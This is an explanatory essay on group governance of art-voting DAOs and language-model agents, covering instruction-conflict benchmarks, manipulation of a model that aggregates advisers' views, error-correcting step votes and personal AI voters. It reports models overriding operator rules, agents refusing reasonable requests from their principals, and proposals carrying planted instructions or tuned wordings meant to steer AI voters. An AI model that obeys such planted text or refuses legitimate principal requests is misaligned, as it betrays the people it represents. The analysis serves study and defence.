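A critic on Botto's forum has argued that most members do unpaid work labeling images while a wealthy few decide policy. Botto does pay its voters, and set aside 138.3 ether for them in 2025, worth roughly $400,000 at that year's average rate. But the payments depend mostly on voting points, so people with few tokens receive little.

One person with enough points can also effectively choose the weekly winner, whatever everyone else prefers, according to BottoDAO's *BIP-95*. It proposed that no account could put more than 100,000 points behind a single image. The voting page posted by MannyBotto (2026) shows that the DAO rejected this limit in May 2026 by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million. Large holders could use all their tokens in this vote on limiting their own influence, so the result doesn't show what most members wanted. Large holders could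 also have easily avoided the limit by using several accounts.

Hudson concedes that the DAO is plutocratic, meaning that wealth gives people power, and hopes that large holders will use their votes sparingly. According to BIP-100, many do hold back, but some spend many points at once and overwhelm smaller voters. A 2024 proposal on Goverland had already tried to limit this by canceling unused points at the end of each week, so that inactive members couldn't save them up.

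Hudson's main answer is to let large holders lend out their points. This would spread voting power among more people, whereas delegation in most DAOs concentrates it. Under BIP-100, anyone who has staked 10,000 tokens can create a pool of points, invite others to vote with those points, and limit how many each person may use. For example, an art school's students could vote with a collector's points and share the income.

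The DAO approved this plan in June 2026 without opposition. Its goals include 500 new participants and twice as many weekly voters within two months of the first stage. The plan could make the training data reflect more people's tastes, but the large holders would choose those people. It also applies only to votes on images, so it doesn't address the complaint about policy.

Outsiders could buy influence over policy fairly cheaply. Chung and Holland report that 100 BOTTO cost less than $6 in March 2026. At that price, the 500,000 tokens needed for a quorum would have cost less than $30,000. A buyer would still have to outvote the large holders and persuade the people running Botto to carry out the result.

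### Why inconsistent choices do little harm

Botto's voters can change their minds every week without ruining earlier work. If a landscape wins one week and a portrait wins the next, the project still has two finished images it can sell. By contrast, a robot that changes direction at every vote may never reach its destination.

Even a Condorcet cycle would do little damage. Suppose two-thirds of voters prefer landscapes to portraits, two-thirds prefer portraits to abstract images, and two-thirds prefer abstract images to landscapes. A Bradley–Terry model trained on an equal number of votes for each pairing would give all three styles the same score, so the software would keep offering all of them.

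The trained models also help the project continue when the voters change. Newcomers choose among images that already reflect years of other people's votes, so they don't need to know the project's history to continue it. In Legion's *Half-Life 2* experiment, by contrast, newcomers had to learn what to do by watching the existing workers. Hudson says the p5.js project showed that Botto also needed a separate memory to keep its work consistent when its language model is replaced.

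The DAO's policy decisions depend on each other more than its choices of images do. In May 2026, members voted over the same four days on limiting large holders' points, shrinking the image pool, and testing the software's own choice of winner. The test used the 20 most popular images instead of the top ten, partly because the proposed limit would have made large holders spread their points more widely. The limit failed, but members had to vote on the test before they knew that.

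## Language models as the steered agent and as the voters

People steer Botto by choosing among finished images. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can instead take instructions in ordinary words, and as an agent it can carry them out by editing files or running other software. Several people can therefore steer one agent by telling it what to do. Language models can also vote, either to catch each other's mistakes or on behalf of absent people.

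### Many instructions and no vote

Suppose Ana tells a shared agent to save a report in one folder, and Ben tells it to use another. Without a vote, the result depends on how the model handles the conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied such conflicts in *Position, Role or Label?* using a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that cannot all be followed. In one scenario, five instructions each require a different way of capitalizing the names in a file.

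The researchers tested 14 models that anyone can download. Most ran both with and without reasoning before they answered, which made 26 configurations. Instructions came from the agent's operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output, and a note saved from an earlier session. Software checked which instruction each of almost 1.9 million replies had followed.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When they were in separate messages, the first won 23% to 63% of the time, and the later message had a clear advantage in 16 of the 26 configurations.

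The two lines in this test were a user's request and a saved note, not requests from two people, but a group would probably have the same problem. If an assistant collected everyone's wishes in one message, whoever decided the order would have a kind of agenda power. If people wrote to the agent separately, many models would favor the last person to write, so everyone would have a reason to wait or repeat themselves.

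In another experiment, the instructions formed two opposing groups of unequal size, such as two against one or four against one. Of the replies that followed either group, 66% to 75% followed the larger one, whereas under a plurality vote all of them would have. Laddha and colleagues had predicted about 68% by adding up each instruction's separate chance of winning. The models therefore behaved much like the lottery in Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which extra support improved an option's odds but didn't guarantee that it would win.

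Twitch players could see that they were in a lottery. But in WhoWins, fewer than 3% of the replies that chose between two instructions mentioned the conflict or expressed doubt, judging by a search for typical phrases. So Ben might never learn that Ana had given a different instruction, or why the agent ignored his.

A group could write a decision rule into the agent's instructions, but the model might not follow it. When the researchers numbered the instructions by priority, the configuration with the highest rate followed the higher-priority instruction in 98.5% of the replies that followed either one. Including replies that followed neither lowered its rate to 87%, and no configuration reached 95% by this measure. It would be safer to have ordinary software count the votes and send the model only the winning instruction, as Legion did with key presses.

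The same applies to limits that no vote should be able to remove. Operators usually put such rules in a system message, which comes first and is meant to govern the whole conversation. In the tests, when a later instruction conflicted with an operator's rule in the system message, Alibaba's Qwen models followed the rule only 6% to 42% of the time. Two OpenAI models that had been trained to rank system messages higher followed it 63% and 76% of the time. A ban on driving near the stairs therefore belongs in the software that controls a robot's motors, where the language model can't override it.

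Most of the test instructions were a single line, and the largest model tested had 122 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading commercial models may handle conflicts better. But when the researchers placed each instruction inside a longer, more realistic text, the success rate of the operator's rule fell by 15 to 30 percentage points in the OpenAI models.

Training a model to be loyal doesn't solve the problem either, because loyalty requires knowing whose side to take. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that represented one person in dealings with an outsider, such as a seller facing a buyer. Nine failed in fewer than a fifth of the trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from the person they represented. If Ana and Ben are both principals, neither is an outsider, so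 an agent that protects Ana's wishes from Ben is disloyal to Ben.

### One model that weighs everyone's views

A group could replace voting with a single model that reads all its members' opinions and then decides. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested how easily misleading opinions sway such a model. One copy of a model, the "representative", answered multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five other copies. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of these other copies to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes, and choosing the right software tool for a task.

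Five honest advisers usually left the representative's accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. Most models also withstood one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five advisers were misleading, Google's Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

A simple majority vote among the five advisers would also have failed once three of them backed the same wrong answer. The representative could have done better by working out the answer itself, but it largely went along with the majority.

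It also had weaknesses that a vote doesn't. When only one adviser was misleading, the representative became less accurate as that adviser's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. In a vote, the same adviser would lose 4 to 1 however much it wrote. Misleading advisers were more persuasive when they ran on a more capable model. If people used such a representative to combine their wishes, those who wrote long, skillful arguments might get more than their share of influence.

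The main experiments used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when the representative was a model trained to reason before answering.

### A million steps decided by votes

Voting works much better when the voters are copies of one model and all have the same simple job. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used step votes to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

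At this length, a very accurate model still needs a way to correct its mistakes. A model with 98% accuracy at each step would get even 100 steps in a row right only about 13% of the time.

The researchers gave every move to fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with the next move and the position that would result. The software kept collecting replies until one reply led every other by three votes, then passed the winning position to the next group of copies.

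To see why a lead of three is so effective, suppose every reply is either the right one or one particular wrong one. In any sequence of votes that the wrong reply wins, it ends up three votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong gives an equally long sequence in which the right reply ends up three ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, the second sequence is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the first. For a lead of k votes, the right reply therefore wins with probability

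pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 98% accuracy, p / (1 − p) is 49, so each vote added to the lead makes a wrong decision about 49 times less likely.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Chance that 1,048,575 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 50 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 2,402 | 96% | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 117,650 | 99.9% | 0.01% |
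| 4 votes | 1 in 5.8 million | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| 5 votes | 1 in 282 million | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

The rule also uses few votes, because it adds more only when the first ones disagree. At 98% accuracy, reaching a lead of three takes 3.1 votes on average. A fixed panel of three voters deciding by majority would use almost as many votes but make a wrong decision once in about 845 steps, nearly 140 times as often.

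GPT-4.1 mini was more than 98% accurate on these moves, making roughly one error per thousand replies of normal length, so a lead of three votes was enough for the whole puzzle. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using more than three million votes, far more than any human crowd would cast on a puzzle.

### What made the million-step vote work

The researchers had put the strategy in every copy's instructions, so the voters did not have to agree on a plan, and their votes only guarded against mistakes in carrying it out. Legion's workers, by contrast, had to choose their own route.

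Each step also had one right answer, and the software could check whether two replies matched exactly. Because the researchers knew the right moves, they could measure the model's accuracy on a sample of steps before deciding how large a lead to require. They acknowledge that the method needs further work for tasks where the model must come up with the plan or where different wordings may mean the same thing.

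The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only partly true. If errors had been spread evenly over the steps, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. They were both wrong at many more steps when the software accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Long replies often came from copies that had become confused, and replies longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time.

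Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted and asked another copy. This removed many of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

More voting can't correct an error that most copies make. If 60% of replies at one unusual step give the same wrong move and the rest give the right one, the wrong move wins 77% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 98% when it must lead by ten. A single step like this would probably ruin the run, however accurate the model was elsewhere. The researchers suggest wording the question differently for each copy or using different models, so that fewer voters share a weakness.

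The same arithmetic applies to people who want different things. If 60% of a group wanted to go left, requiring a larger lead would only make that side more certain to win.

### Personal AI voters

DAO members often want different things, but most don't vote. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of Ethereum, proposed giving each member a personal AI voter. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* summarizes his argument that the basic problem is limited attention. A DAO may ask its members to judge thousands of proposals on many subjects, and few people have the time or knowledge to follow even one closely.

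Buterin objects to delegation, the usual remedy, because people have little influence after they hand their votes to a delegate, and a small group ends up with the power. He proposes instead that each person have a private language model trained on their writing and values. Rodrigues (2026) reports that these models would handle routine votes and refer only critical issues to their owners.

The plan would also use prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to reward good proposals and help filter out spam. Cryptography would protect voters' identities and private data and make it harder to bribe or pressure them. One cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a fact, such as their right to vote, without revealing anything else.

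A month earlier, Buterin had suggested AI as a remedy for decision fatigue, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). Grandi described the underlying difficulty before today's language models, observing in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) that direct democracy clashes with the size and complexity of modern societies.

Personal AI voters would make a DAO much harder to capture if they represented their owners well. If they raised turnout from 4.3% to 50%, a bloc opposed by everyone else would need a third of all votes instead of about 4%. AI voters could also read every proposal's code, which might have exposed the payment hidden in the BonkDAO proposal.

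### Objections to AI voters

The most basic objection is that the AI voter has to guess what its owner wants. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that a machine would interpret people's values instead of letting people express them directly. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival voting system, in which people make seven decisions a day and may spend an hour or two on them. That system leaves the choice to people but requires attention that most DAO members have been unwilling to give.

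Someone also has to supervise the AI voters. Schneider argues in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that using AI in governance probably just shifts people's effort to managing the bots. If an AI voter casts 2,000 votes a year and its owner checks one in twenty, the owner still has to study 100 proposals, more than many DAO members read now. An owner who checks no votes won't notice if the AI voter has misunderstood their views or is relying on views they no longer hold.

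Proposals can also contain text meant to manipulate the AI voter. According to ForkLog, Buterin himself warned in September 2025 that if an AI allocated money, people would plant instructions wherever it might look, telling it to pay them. Giving each person their own AI voter doesn't remove this danger, because every AI voter has to read the proposal.

The WhoWins experiments suggest that such text may be hard to resist. When a user's instruction conflicted with a line in a tool's output, the model followed the tool's line between 21% and 47% of the time, depending on the configuration. Those lines were ordinary settings that a model might reasonably follow, so the figures don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

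### How closely an AI voter matched real DAOs

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Lido and Uniswap. The voter used GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, to read each proposal, the forum discussion, the votes so far, market data, and the results of similar proposals. The researchers told it to choose the option that would most help the organization grow in the long term.

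The AI voter chose the winning option 92.5% of the time. Human voters who had taken part in at least five votes chose the winner 76.6% of the time on average. Seeing the votes already cast made little difference to the AI voter's results, since it still chose the winner 91.7% of the time when it had only information from before voting opened.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, however. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had no more than 60%, the AI voter matched the result only 54.2% of the time. On contested proposals with a simple yes-or-no choice, it matched the result 58% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin.

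Matching the winner is also a poor test of whether an AI voter represents someone. A faithful AI voter for someone who often votes against the majority would often lose too. DAO-AI did not represent any particular person. If every member used it with the same instructions, they would all tend to vote the same way, and the DAO would lose any record of how its members disagreed.

In contested votes, DAO-AI agreed with 67% of individual voters on average but with only 45% of the voting power, so it tended to side with the larger number of people against the large token holders. The researchers hadn't asked it to do this. Small holders might welcome it, but an AI voter working for a large holder should have sided with the large holders.

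Capponi and colleagues also looked for signs that the AI voter made good decisions. Token prices rose after about half of the yes-or-no votes, whether the researchers counted the options the AI chose or the ones the DAOs adopted. This similarity is weak evidence of good judgment because the AI and the DAOs usually chose the same option.

A more useful test would give each AI voter one member's past votes and writing, then compare its choices with that member's later votes, especially when the member lost. Shah and colleagues simulated artificial delegates that worked roughly this way, but they also simulated the people the delegates represented.

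### When many AI voters run on the same model

If a thousand people each had a personal AI voter, many of those voters could run on the same model, so their opinions might not be independent. Their owners' different values should still lead to different votes on a question such as whether to spend money now or save it. But on a factual question, such as whether a piece of code is safe, voters that share a model may all make the same mistake. The jury theorem's conclusion that large groups are accurate would then no longer hold.

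Adding voters helps much less when their errors are even modestly correlated. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of r, their average vote is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 voters are only about as reliable as 10 independent ones.

Shared weaknesses would also help attackers. Someone who wanted to pass a harmful proposal could privately run the same model as the voters, try thousands of wordings, and submit the one that worked best. Today an attacker can usually count on absent members not voting. If the wording fooled their AI voters, the AIs would cast those members' votes for the proposal, which would also help it meet the quorum.

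The company that supplied the model would gain influence as well. If an update made the model slightly more cautious, thousands of votes could change on the same day without any member changing their mind. A DAO can see when one delegate holds 40% of the votes, but it may not know when 40% of its members' AI voters run on the same model.

Some DAO software already lets many members share one AI voter. DeGov's *Agent Voting* describes an AI delegate that analyzes proposals, votes for everyone who has delegated to it, and publishes its reasons with each vote. This makes the concentration of voting power easier to see than if a thousand members each had an identical personal AI voter, and members can dispute a single set of reasons. But one successful manipulation of the delegate would control all the votes it holds.

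Personal AI voters might be somewhat more independent than copies of one model solving a puzzle, because each would have different instructions and information about its owner. This resembles the varied wording that Meyerson and colleagues suggest. Using several different models would help more, provided they didn't tend to make the same mistakes. A DAO could also ask a random sample of members to vote directly on each proposal, and delay the decision if their votes differed sharply from the AI votes.

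A robot that takes a vote every ten seconds could not wait for such a check. AI voters could keep up with it all day, but a person warned about a critical step would have only a few seconds to understand it and respond. The AI voters' owners would have to decide beforehand which steps the AI voters may decide alone, and have the robot stop and wait at the others.
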